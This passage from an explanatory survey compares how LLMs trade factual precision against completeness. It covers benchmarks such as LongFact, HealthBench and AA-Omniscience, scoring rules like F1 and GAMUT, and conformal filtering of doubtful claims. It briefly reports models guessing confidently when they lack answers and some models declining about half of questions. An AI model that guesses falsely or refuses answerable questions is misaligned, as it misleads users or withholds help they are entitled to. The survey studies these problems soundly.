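The experiment also used only GPT-4o, and other models may behave differently. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compared how accurately several models gave the same facts when answering short questions and longer ones that asked for several facts at once. Most models were right only 30–50% of the time, and nearly all did worse on the long questions. They were less accurate on facts requested later in a question, and a wrong answer made the next one more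 likely to be wrong.

Facts exhaustion can't explain this result, because the questions determined which facts the models had to give. Position and earlier errors evidently matter for some tasks. Exhaustion probably matters more when the model can choose what to include, as in a biography.

### Comparing different models

Zhao and colleagues compared a model with itself. Jafari and colleagues, who also proposed weighting facts by importance, compared six models on the same questions. They described how much each model wrote with a claim-to-fact ratio:

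ρ = |C| / |F|

Here |C| is the average number of claims in the model's answers and |F| is the average number of reference facts per question. The LongFact questions had 7.4 reference facts on average, so a ratio of 8.1 means about 60 claims per answer. These are the results on LongFact, with all facts weighted equally:

| Model | Claim-to-fact ratio | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | 35.9% | 30.3% |
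| Mistral 7B | 4.6 | 35.5% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 34.4% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.2 | 38.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3 | 36.5% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8.1 | 28.6% | 44.4% |

Only Gemini, which wrote far more than the others, had high recall and low precision. GPT-4o mini had the highest precision and almost the same recall. (The paper's text describes its precision as the lowest, but the table shows the opposite.) Gemini made about 21 more claims per answer than GPT-4o mini, but by these averages only about two of them were supported, and together they covered only about 0.1 more reference facts.

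The other two sets of questions showed no such trade-off. On biographies, Gemini had the highest precision and recall, and made about as many claims as the Llama models. On LongForm, Gemini made the most claims, but Llama 3.1 70B made a third fewer and had slightly higher precision and recall.

This does not contradict the experiment with GPT-4o. A stronger model can provide more information with fewer mistakes, so a comparison between models can hide a trade-off within each model. Jafari and colleagues did not have any model answer the same question at different lengths. Wu and colleagues found in 2023 that training can also improve factuality and completeness together, although relevance fell.

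Both studies used the same 183 people for their biographies, but Jafari and colleagues' models scored 6–14% for precision, while GPT-4o scored over 90% at every length. Most of the gap probably comes from the evidence used to check the claims, though GPT-4o is also a stronger model. Jafari and colleagues checked every claim against one set of documents per question, while BAFE can search the web separately for each claim.

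A fixed set of documents also puts long answers at a disadvantage. The further an answer goes beyond the documents, the lower its precision, even if everything in it is true. Gemini's low precision on LongFact may therefore be partly due to the method.

### Faithful summaries that leave things out

In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) had people check 2,025 summaries for faithfulness and completeness. Nine models each summarized the same 225 texts, which included news, government reports, science fiction and meeting transcripts. The researchers picked texts that had led at least one model to make something up, so the summaries probably contain more errors than usual. As in FineSurE, the faithfulness score is the share of sentences without errors, and the completeness score is the share of key facts covered.

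| Source texts | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Short, not dialogue | 92.1% | 67.0% |
| Long, not dialogue | 93.1% | 31.7% |
| Short dialogue | 91.0% | 56.0% |
| Long dialogue | 88.0% | 44.8% |

For long source texts without dialogue, completeness was less than half as high as for short ones, but faithfulness was no lower. Completeness fell partly because the long texts had more key facts to cover (about 14 in the first drafts of the key-fact lists, compared with 8 for short texts).

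Models that scored low on faithfulness usually scored low on completeness too. Phi-2, a small open model, scored 81.2% for faithfulness and 34.0% for completeness, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 96.8% and 66.3%. Among the strongest models, the two scores were only weakly related. Claude 2.1 had the highest faithfulness, at 97.4%, but covered only 50.4% of the key facts. Mixtral was almost as faithful, at 96.6%, and covered 63.5%.

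Lee and colleagues also tested whether summaries that use more of their own wording contain more errors. This matters for completeness because fitting more facts into a short summary usually means merging and rephrasing sentences. They measured abstractiveness, the share of a summary's words and word sequences that don't appear in the source. More abstractive summaries tended to be slightly less faithful for small models that predate LLMs (correlation −0.24) and for open LLMs (−0.14). For commercial LLMs, the strongest models tested, the correlation was 0.05, which is not statistically different from zero.

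Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) did a similar study with novels in *FABLES*. They paid 14 people $200 per book to check five models' summaries of new novels they had recently read for pleasure. The 26 books averaged 121,000 tokens and the summaries about 600, so any summary had to leave out nearly everything. The readers judged each claim in a summary and then commented on the summary as a whole. The fourth column of the table is the product of the second and third.

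| Model | Claims per summary | Faithful claims | Faithful claims per summary | Summaries criticized for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.9 | 90.9% | 20.8 | 52.0% |
| GPT-4 | 26.2 | 78.2% | 20.5 | 65.4% |
| Mixtral | 27.5 | 68.7% | 18.9 | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 21.7 | 77.6% | 16.8 | 80.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23.2 | 71.5% | 16.6 | 84.6% |

Readers complained about omissions in more than half of every model's summaries. The most faithful model, Claude 3 Opus, also had the fewest of these complaints, the opposite of what a trade-off between faithfulness and completeness would predict. Among the other models, faithfulness did not predict these complaints well. Readers criticized GPT-4 and Mixtral for omissions equally often, although GPT-4's share of faithful claims was almost 10 percentage points higher. GPT-4 Turbo was about as faithful as GPT-4 but had more complaints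 about omissions.

The number of faithful claims per summary matches the complaints better than the percentage does. With only five models, this could be a coincidence, but it makes sense because a false claim takes up space that a true one could have filled.

Events were the most common omission, with 33% to 65% of summaries leaving some out, depending on the model. Some gaps seem to come from how models process long texts. At least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much space to the end of the book at the expense of the beginning. These percentages come from readers' general comments, so they show how many summaries had a noticeable omission, not how much each one left out.

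### Answering from memory and from supplied passages

Fuller answers may lose accuracy mainly when a model relies on memory, though the evidence only partly supports this. GPT-4o had to write its biographies from memory, whereas a model summarizing a text is given the facts. A model answering from supplied passages should therefore be able to write more without guessing.

Longer answers tend to cover more when a system can look things up. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes one team's entries in the TREC contest for RAG systems. Among answers to the same question, the average rank correlation between length and the share of nuggets covered was 0.42 in one batch of questions and 0.72 in another.

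But having the documents does not make an answer complete. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in 2025 fully covered only 39% of the vital nuggets when people did the scoring. When GPT-4.1 matched the same nuggets to the same answers, the entry scored 48%. The best scores in 2026 were much higher, 67% to 89% depending on the batch, but an LLM assigned them, so they may be too high as well.

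These figures cover only completeness, and longer answers can be less faithful even when they draw on the same passages. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared 50 concise, 50 neutral and 50 verbose answers. The concise answers had the highest faithfulness scores, but the order reversed after a statistical adjustment for length, with verbose answers at 0.82, neutral ones at 0.79 and concise ones at 0.71. The researchers attribute part of the concise answers' advantage to their brevity.

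The adjustment is hard to interpret because the three styles differ mainly in length. Readers see the answers without the adjustment, and the shorter ones were more faithful.

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, studied where errors occur in long summaries. They had models summarize Wikipedia texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens at up to 30% of the source's length, or 1,600 to 2,000 words for the longest texts. They then split each summary into five equal parts and scored each part by checking its claims against the source. In Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of the longest texts, the score fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. Mistral 7B showed no consistent decline. For six of the eight source lengths, its last part scored at least as well as the average of the first four.

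Human-written news summaries scored lower in the middle and recovered at the end, so the weak endings are not a natural feature of summaries. Yang and colleagues suspect that, as they write, some models pay too much attention to their own earlier sentences and too little to the source. Llama showed this shift and Mistral didn't, but two models are too few to establish the cause. Having Llama summarize the source in chunks and then merge the results raised the score of the last part from 0.64 to 0.75.

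Llama's summaries did not become less faithful overall as they grew longer. By a separate measure, about 83% of the sentences were faithful when the source had 1,000 tokens and about 87% when it had 8,000, with no steady trend in between. The summaries grew about eightfold, but so did the sources, so the model always had enough material. GPT-4o had no source text to draw on when it wrote longer biographies from memory.

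A supplied text can also be too short to support a longer answer. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), models rewrote doctors' replies to patients to make them more empathetic. Rewrites of replies over 600 characters contained about as many facts as the originals, while rewrites of replies under 200 characters contained 1.45 to 1.90 times as many, depending on the model. Precision was 12 to 23 percentage points lower for the short replies than for the long ones in every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose precision stayed between 0.90 and 0.95. Mistral's precision was 0.65 on short replies and 0.88 on long ones.

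The more useful question is probably whether the model has enough reliable material, from memory or a document, for the length of the answer. Either source can fall short.

Length limits also affect models differently. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), limiting the length of summaries reduced the rate of unfaithful content from 9.0% to 5.6% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but raised it from 15.7% to 18.2% for Jais, a model built for Arabic and English. The rate for ALLaM, another Arabic model, stayed near 1% with or without the limit, and its length-limited summaries still covered about 80% of the source's claims.

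Supplying more documents gives a model more material to draw on, but it does not always make the output more faithful. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) added source documents one at a time. Most models' summaries of news became steadily more faithful. Summaries of scientific papers from two collections became less faithful at first and then recovered.

More searching can also make citations less accurate. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined research reports by 14 models. When the models searched more, their citations still led to working, relevant pages, but the pages supported the claims less often.

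Some of these losses may come from how researchers check citations. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) describes a research system that covered more evidence than a simpler version of itself but had less accurate citations when the researchers checked each one separately. That method underrates claims that combine several sources, because no single source fully supports them. When the researchers checked all of a claim's citations together in 20 sampled cases, the two versions were almost equally accurate, at 90.5% and 90.4%.

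## How scoring rules weigh a missing fact against a false one

GPT-4o's longer biographies contained more true claims and more false ones. Any score that combines completeness with factuality determines how much a false claim counts relative to a missing one, even if its designers never discussed that weighting.

Suppose a scoring rule gives 1 point for a true claim, subtracts p points for a false one and gives nothing for a missing one. A writer who is unsure of a claim raises the expected score by including it if the chance that it is true is higher than p / (1 + p). This break-even chance is 50% if the penalty for a false claim equals the reward for a true one, 67% if the penalty is twice the reward and 20% if it is a quarter of the reward. Most scoring rules don't state a penalty for errors, but their break-even chance is easy to work out.

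### Two answers and six rules

Suppose a question calls for 10 facts. Answer A makes 6 claims, all true, and covers 5 of the facts. Answer B makes 20 claims, 17 of them true. It covers 7 of the 10 facts and gets the other 3 wrong.

Answer A scores higher than answer B on precision alone, 1.00 to 0.85. Precision doesn't penalize omissions, so an answer with a single safe sentence can score 100%. On recall alone, which ignores errors, B scores higher, 0.70 to 0.50.

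The usual compromise is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), which lies closer to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

A scores 2 × 1.00 × 0.50 / 1.50 = 0.67 and B scores 2 × 0.85 × 0.70 / 1.55 = 0.77, so B wins. F1 penalizes guessing lightly. If A's writer added a claim about one more needed fact, the score would rise to 0.75 if the claim was right and fall only to 0.63 if it was wrong, so adding it raises the expected score if its chance of being true is above about 33%. When every true claim matches one needed fact, the break-even chance is always half the current F1, so it can't exceed 50%.

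A more general formula, F-beta, lets the designer choose the balance:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 1 this is F1. With β = 0.5, precision counts for more and A wins narrowly, by 0.83 to 0.82.

The GAMUT rule gives 1 point for a covered fact, 0 for a missing one and −2 for a contradicted one, and it counts each contradicted fact twice in the denominator. If all ten facts are equally important, A scores 5/10, or 0.50, and B scores (7 − 6)/(7 + 6), or 0.08. The table also includes a simpler rule, which subtracts one point for each contradicted fact and divides by ten, and F1@10, a version of F1 that needs no list of facts.

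| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Break-even chance for A's next fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 30% |
| F1@10 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 38% |
| Plus one, minus one | 0.50 | 0.40 | 50% |
| F0.5 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 63% |
| GAMUT | 0.50 | 0.08 | 69% |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.85 | 100% |

B addresses five more of the needed facts than A and gets two of them (40%) right. Rules with a break-even chance below 40% give B the higher score, and rules with a break-even chance above 40% give it to A.

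Chen and colleagues set the penalty at 2 so that a cautious answer would outrank a confident, wrong one, but their argument doesn't require exactly 2. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted fewer of their checks than Gemini 3.1 Pro but missed more of them. If all checks counted equally, the penalty for a contradiction would have to be about 4.6 times the credit for a covered fact before Claude moved ahead, so Gemini's lead doesn't depend on the penalty being exactly 2.

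### F1@K and the target number of claims

Ordinary F1 needs a list of the facts a good answer should contain. Wei and colleagues avoided this in 2024 with F1@K, which they introduced alongside the SAFE checker and LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions on 38 topics. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues give the formulas as

R_K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K)

Recall is S/K, capped at 1, where S is the number of supported claims in the answer and K is the number a good answer is supposed to have. With K = 10, answer A has 6 supported claims and a recall of 0.6, while answer B has 17 and a recall of 1. Below the cap, each supported claim raises recall, even if the question didn't call for it.

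The result depends heavily on K. If K is 6, A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.92. A scores higher for any K up to 7, and B scores higher from 8 upward. Wei and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also use a median. Jafari and colleagues call such targets brittle because the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the reader wants, and can't be inferred from how many claims models usually make.

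A fixed K misjudges answers to questions that need far fewer or far more than K claims. With K = 64, a perfect answer that needs only 8 claims has a recall of 0.125 and an F1@64 of 0.22, and adding true but irrelevant statements would raise its score. An answer with 64 true claims scores 1.00 even if the question called for 150.

*HalluLens* (2025) reports LongFact scores for older models. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but its F1@64 was 73.5, or about 39 supported claims per answer. A reader who wanted a short, reliable answer might well have preferred Haiku.

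Jafari and colleagues used a list of reference facts instead, and reported precision, recall and F1. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest recall but ranked fourth of six on F1. GPT-4o mini ranked first with an F1 of 36.8%, lower than both its precision and its recall. This can happen because F1 is calculated for each answer and then averaged, and an answer that scores well on only precision or only recall gets a low F1.

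### HealthBench: prices set by doctors

In HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, physicians decide separately for each question how much a missing or false fact affects the score. The benchmark contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, some with patients or other members of the public and some with health professionals. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* that physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, with each criterion worth between −10 and +10 points. The score is the sum of the points for every criterion the reply meets, divided by the sum of the positive points available. A negative total becomes 0.

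One user writes that a patient with hemophilia has a joint bleed that won't stop and that the patient's blood pressure is falling despite treatment. These are the criteria and the points that one reply received:

| Criterion | Points available | Points received |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | −10 |
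| Mentions giving fluids to support blood pressure | +7 | +7 |
| Gives specific doses for replacing the clotting factor | +8 | 0 |

The reply earned −3 of a possible 25 points, so it scored 0. It would have earned 17 points (68%) if it had opened by telling the user to call for help, or 7 points (28%) if it had said so further down. Omitting the instruction rather than opening with it lowered the total by 20 points, because the reply missed the positive criterion and also triggered the negative one. Under the GAMUT rule, an omission never lowers the total by more than the credit the missing item would have earned.

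The penalty for a similar omission can differ between questions. In another example, the reply again failed to recommend emergency care, this time for a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis who was rapidly getting worse. No negative criterion covered this omission, so the reply lost 5 of 10 points and scored 50%.

Turning negative totals into 0 has a drawback. Once an answer is at 0, another dangerous statement makes no difference to its score.

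HealthBench assigns each criterion to one of five axes, so the same judgments produce both an overall score and separate results for each axis. Accuracy includes expressing uncertainty where the evidence is weak, completeness covers the necessary steps and risks, and context awareness includes asking for missing details. The other two axes are communication quality, which combines structure with ease of understanding, and instruction following.

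Ravichandran and colleagues work for Synduct, a company that makes a medical assistant called DR. INFO. They tested it on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 conversations that models find difficult:

| Axis | DR. INFO |
|---|---|
| Communication quality | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 0.73 |
| Instruction following | 0.71 |
| Context awareness | 0.62 |
| Completeness | 0.58 |
| Overall | 0.68 |

Completeness was the weakest axis, which fits the GAMUT finding that models leave out more than they get wrong. The general-purpose models scored much lower overall. GPT-5 scored 0.46, higher than the later GPT-5.1 (0.40) and GPT-5.2 (0.42), while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.19 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.02. The comparison comes from a company that tested its own product, which searches medical sources, against scores others had published for the general models, so the size of its lead is somewhat uncertain. All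 the general models have newer successors.

### Counting only the claims that matter

Apart from HealthBench's points and GAMUT's three levels of importance, the rules described so far treat all errors as equally serious. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can hide whether an answer gets the main point wrong. Suppose someone asks how many planets are in the solar system. One long answer opens with "nine" instead of "eight", and another mixes up the order of Earth and Venus. Each contains one error among many true claims, so their precision is about the same, although only the first answers the question wrongly.

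Their solution has three steps:

1. Split the answer into claims, as FActScore does.
2. Have an LLM rank the claims by how directly they answer the question, ignoring whether they are true, and label each one vital, okay or less important.
3. Calculate precision over the vital claims only. A stricter version checks whether any vital claim is wrong.

They also calculate recall over the vital nuggets only. To test these measures, they had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each. It then made two altered copies of each answer, one with the most important piece of information removed and one with it changed. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the changed copy replaced "Apache" with "Sioux" at the first mention.

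| Measure | Original answer | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a single answer | | | |
| Precision, all claims | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision, vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall, all nuggets | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Recall, vital nuggets | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Open-ended questions | | | |
| Precision, all claims | 83.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
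| Precision, vital claims | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.4% |

On questions with a single answer, a false key fact lowered precision by 24 points when only vital claims were counted, compared with 6 points for ordinary precision. On open-ended questions the drops were 7 and 5 points, so counting only vital claims helped little. It didn't help detect a missing key fact on either type of question, because precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out.

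Open-ended questions are harder because it is often unclear what matters most. In a biography, a person's birthplace might matter more or less than their job. The LLM labeled about 11 of 29 claims as vital in answers to open-ended questions, compared with about 4 of 22 in answers to questions with a single answer.

The strict version flagged 90% of the single-answer replies with a false key fact, but also 45% of the originals, some of which probably contained errors. GPT-4o wrote, altered and scored the answers, so the test is weak evidence of how people would label the same claims.

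Leaving out the less important claims is a crude form of weighting, since an error in one of them doesn't affect the score. Wanner and colleagues also tried weights that decline steadily down the ranking, but kept this version out of their main measures because it assumes that every claim matters more than the one below it, which is seldom true. They don't settle where the weights should come from, but suggest that the weights may have to depend on users' preferences and the question.

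*MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer the question and gives a claim more weight if more of them mention it. This is the pyramid method with models in place of people, so a claim can get a high weight just because models often make it.

### Guessing or declining on short questions

Short questions make the choice easier to measure, because a model either gives an answer or declines. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, gave 36 models 6,000 difficult factual questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The models had no search tools, and the instructions said that declining was better than giving a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues, who work for the testing firm Artificial Analysis, report two measures:

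Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Here c is the number of correct answers, p the partly correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the questions the model declined. The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so guessing raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above 50%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined.

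Only three models scored above zero. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81% on the rest, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions. Claude Opus 4.1 was correct on 36% and wrong on about 31%, and it had the highest index, 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

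The penalty of 1 is also a choice here. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct on only 16% of the questions and wrong on about 22%. If the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about twice the credit for a right one, Haiku would rank above Opus, though a model that always declined would then beat both.

Newer models still differ widely. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test, 57%, but guessed far more often than its rivals. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had roughly halved the rate of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without losing accuracy. The October figures come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* and the November figure from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*

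| Month in 2026 | Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 | 86% |
| April | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 50% |
| April | Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% |
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 51% |
| October | Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| October | Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

Some leading models guess more than half the time when they lack the answer, while others almost never do. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra both guess more often than the earlier versions in the table, so the rate doesn't fall steadily with each release. The comparison over time is rough because the models ran at different effort settings and the firm has revised the test.

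Two models can know equally much and still differ in how often they give false answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each gave a suitable answer to 38.8% of the questions. Llama gave a false answer to 30.0% and Gemma to 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often. Models can also decline too often. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, and the study recommends that a model that declines at least tell users where to find reliable information.

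These results may not carry over to long answers. A model that declines a short question gives the user nothing, but in a long answer it can leave out one doubtful fact without the user knowing that anything is missing.

### Who should set the price

Many benchmarks do not penalize wrong answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines four widely used tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and mathematics, and finds that none gives credit for declining to answer. Guessing therefore never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Wrong answers in medicine or law do extra harm only when a company puts the model to use, and the test's designers may know little about that use.

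The penalty for a missing or false fact should depend on how much harm it does and whether the reader can catch it. In medicine, a false dose can injure a patient, and so can leaving out the advice to call an ambulance. No single ratio between the two penalties fits both cases. If failing to mention an emergency does four times as much harm as raising a false alarm, a warning is worth including when its chance of being right is above 20%. For a drug dose, a false statement might well do more harm than an omission. This is a strong argument for the HealthBench approach, in which doctors assign points to each criterion for the situation in question. That approach is expensive, and other doctors might assign different points.

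Someone reading about a city's history out of curiosity faces smaller harms. They may want breadth and can look up anything that seems odd, so a rule like F1 is defensible. But a reader new to the subject can have trouble spotting false statements, and unchecked errors may spread further. A reader who plans to quote the answer to the same question in print needs a rule that penalizes errors more heavily. Ideally, the penalty would depend on the use as well as the topic, but a benchmark designer usually has to guess the use.

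### One score or several

Reporting precision and recall separately avoids having to decide how much a missing fact should count against a false one. Developers can also see what to fix, since an F1 of 0.67 could come from an answer that is entirely accurate but covers half the facts, or from one that covers every fact but is half wrong. Readers can then weigh the two scores according to their own needs.

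The case for a combined score is that people eventually have to choose one system, and training usually needs a single number to raise. Separate scores are also easy to inflate, since an answer can do well on factuality by saying very little or on completeness by saying everything. Anyone who picks a system by comparing the two scores is also weighting one against the other, without stating the weights.

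According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy on AA-Omniscience and the hallucination rate as separate parts of its overall index of model ability, with weights of 10% and 5%. Together, the weights still determine how likely a guess must be to be right before it raises the total. For a model that gets half the questions right and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, that threshold is about 67%. The threshold varies by model because the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get right, so each new correct answer shrinks that group and slightly raises the rate.

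Publishing both scores and the penalty at which the ranking changes would help most readers more than publishing either score alone. For answers A and B, that penalty is two-thirds of a point per contradicted fact. Readers who would penalize errors more than that should choose A, and those who would penalize them less should choose B.

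## What is lost when doubtful claims are removed

The simplest way to raise an answer's factual precision is to delete the claims that are most likely to be false. This works with any model because it requires no new text. But the program that picks the claims will sometimes delete true ones, and what remains may no longer answer the question.

### Conformal filtering

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, turned this idea into a method with a statistical guarantee. They borrowed it from conformal prediction, a technique that uses examples with known answers to control the error rate on new ones. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, α. If α is 0.2, at least 80% of the filtered answers should contain no false claims at all. The method has four steps:

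1. **Split.** GPT-4 answers the question and breaks its answer into claims.
2. **Score.** GPT-4 answers the same question five more times. A claim's score depends on how many of these answers support it, since a model tends to repeat what it knows and to vary what it invents.
3. **Calibrate.** People check every claim in the answers to n calibration questions. For each answer, a program finds the lowest threshold that removes all the false claims. It sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
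4. **Delete.** For a new question, the program deletes every claim that scores below the threshold, and GPT-4 joins the others into a text.

Suppose there are nine calibration questions and α is 0.2. The program uses the eighth-smallest threshold, because (9 + 1) × (1 − 0.2) = 8. If the sorted thresholds are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 6, that threshold is 4, so the program keeps only claims that at least four of the five extra answers support. The threshold of 6 comes from an answer with a false claim that all five extra answers repeated, so removing that claim would mean deleting the whole answer.

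### Five claims and two thresholds

Here is a made-up answer to the question of why Venus is hotter than Mercury, filtered at two thresholds:

| Claim | True? | Score | Threshold 2 | Threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus has a thick atmosphere. | Yes | 5 | Kept | Kept |
| The atmosphere traps heat that the ground gives off. | Yes | 2 | Kept | Deleted |
| The trapped heat keeps the surface at about 460 °C. | Yes | 4 | Kept | Kept |
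| The clouds of Venus are made of water. | No | 3 | Kept | Deleted |
| Venus spins faster than Earth. | No | 1 | Deleted | Deleted |

The original answer has a precision of 3/5, or 60%. A threshold of 2 raises it to 75% without deleting any true claims. A threshold of 4 raises it to 100% but deletes one of the three true claims, the one that explains why Venus is hot. No threshold could keep that explanation and delete the false claim about the clouds, which are mostly sulfuric acid, because the false claim has a higher score. This can happen when a model repeats a common mistake more consistently than a correct explanation.

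Counting claims alone would not show this loss. If a true claim adds one point and a false claim subtracts one, both filtered answers score 2 (3 − 1 and 2 − 0).

### What the guarantee promises

The guarantee is

P(every claim kept is true) ≥ 1 − α

Under mild assumptions, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the filter is not much stricter than necessary. With 50 calibration questions, the probability exceeds the target by at most 2 percentage points.

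The guarantee is an average over all questions. If two-thirds of the questions are about famous people, a filter could reach 80% overall when 95% of the answers about famous people are free of errors but only 50% of the answers about obscure people are. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions per dataset into halves, calibrating on one half and testing on the other, the result had a standard deviation of about 9 points.

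The guarantee also requires new questions to resemble the calibration questions. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that it did not hold when the type of input changed or when the input contained distracting material.

The guarantee doesn't limit how much of the answer is removed. An answer with no claims contains no false ones, so it counts as a success.

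### How much survives

Mohri and Hashimoto checked the claims themselves, using Google. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80% but deleted around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and filtering removed a quarter of the claims. For competition math problems, a similar gain required removing only about a tenth.

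Many filtered biographies were still useful. The biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date of birth and award nominations but still described his career. But filtering removed everything from the biography of the athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera, and the reader got only a sentence recommending a search engine.

Stricter targets can leave most answers empty. Two later studies applied conformal filtering, with a 95% target, to answers that models wrote from retrieved documents. The GPT-4o-mini results below come from *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), and the others come from *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026). An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the other two in its row.

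| Model | Questions | Fully supported, counting empty answers | Not empty | Fully supported among those not empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA, which needs several documents | 97.2% | 10.8% | 74%* |
| GPT-4o-mini | Natural Questions, from Google searches | 96.4% | 9.7% | 63%* |
| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 98%* | 51.2% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 97%* | 60.2% | 94.6% |

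GPT-4o-mini nominally met the target, but about nine in ten of its answers were empty, and 26% to 37% of the rest still contained an unsupported claim. On TriviaQA, the non-empty answers were about as reliable as the target required. Trivia questions usually ask for one well-known fact, which probably makes true claims easier to tell from false ones.

In their test of conformal filtering, Chen and colleagues therefore also measure what is lost. They calculate the share of answers that are not empty, the share of true claims that survive, and sufficient correctness, which measures whether the remaining text contains enough to answer the question. They also calculate sufficient correctness for only the answers that were sufficient before filtering, so that the model's own omissions aren't counted as losses from the filter. At threshold 4, the Venus answer keeps two of its three true claims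 but doesn't contain enough to answer the question.

A better confidence score would reduce these losses, and it need not take much computation. In the same study, small entailment models that compared each claim with a reference text matched or outperformed LLM scorers with less than a hundredth of the computation.

### When a remaining claim depends on a deleted one

Conformal filtering judges each claim separately, so it can delete a claim that a later one depends on. At threshold 4, the Venus answer reads "Venus has a thick atmosphere. The trapped heat keeps the surface at about 460 °C", and the reader has to guess what trapped the heat. One of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples has the same fault. GPT-4 wrote that the Indian high jumper Sharad Kumar had polio as a child and took up sport despite this. The filtered biography says that he pursued sport "despite his condition" but leaves out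 what the condition was. Judges of summaries would mark this as a missing reference.

Removing claims does more damage in an argument. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give the example of a math problem about points on a straight line. GPT-4 calculated the slope in two ways, set the results equal to find one unknown, and then made an arithmetic mistake with another unknown. A filter for doubtful claims removed the mistake but also one of the two slopes. The next step still began "Setting these equal", although only one slope remained.

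Their remedy is a stricter standard, which they call coherent factuality. An ordered list of claims y₁, …, yₙ meets it if

for every i, yᵢ is deducible from y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, the question X and the accepted background knowledge

They leave "deducible" undefined because it depends on the reader. A mathematician may accept a step that a schoolchild needs explained.

To filter by this standard, GPT-4o first draws a graph of which claims depend on which. For each possible threshold, a program deletes the claims that are too risky, then every claim that depends on a deleted one. This leaves a few shortened versions of the answer. The program then picks a threshold from calibration questions much as before, except that people judge whether each version as a whole is coherently factual.

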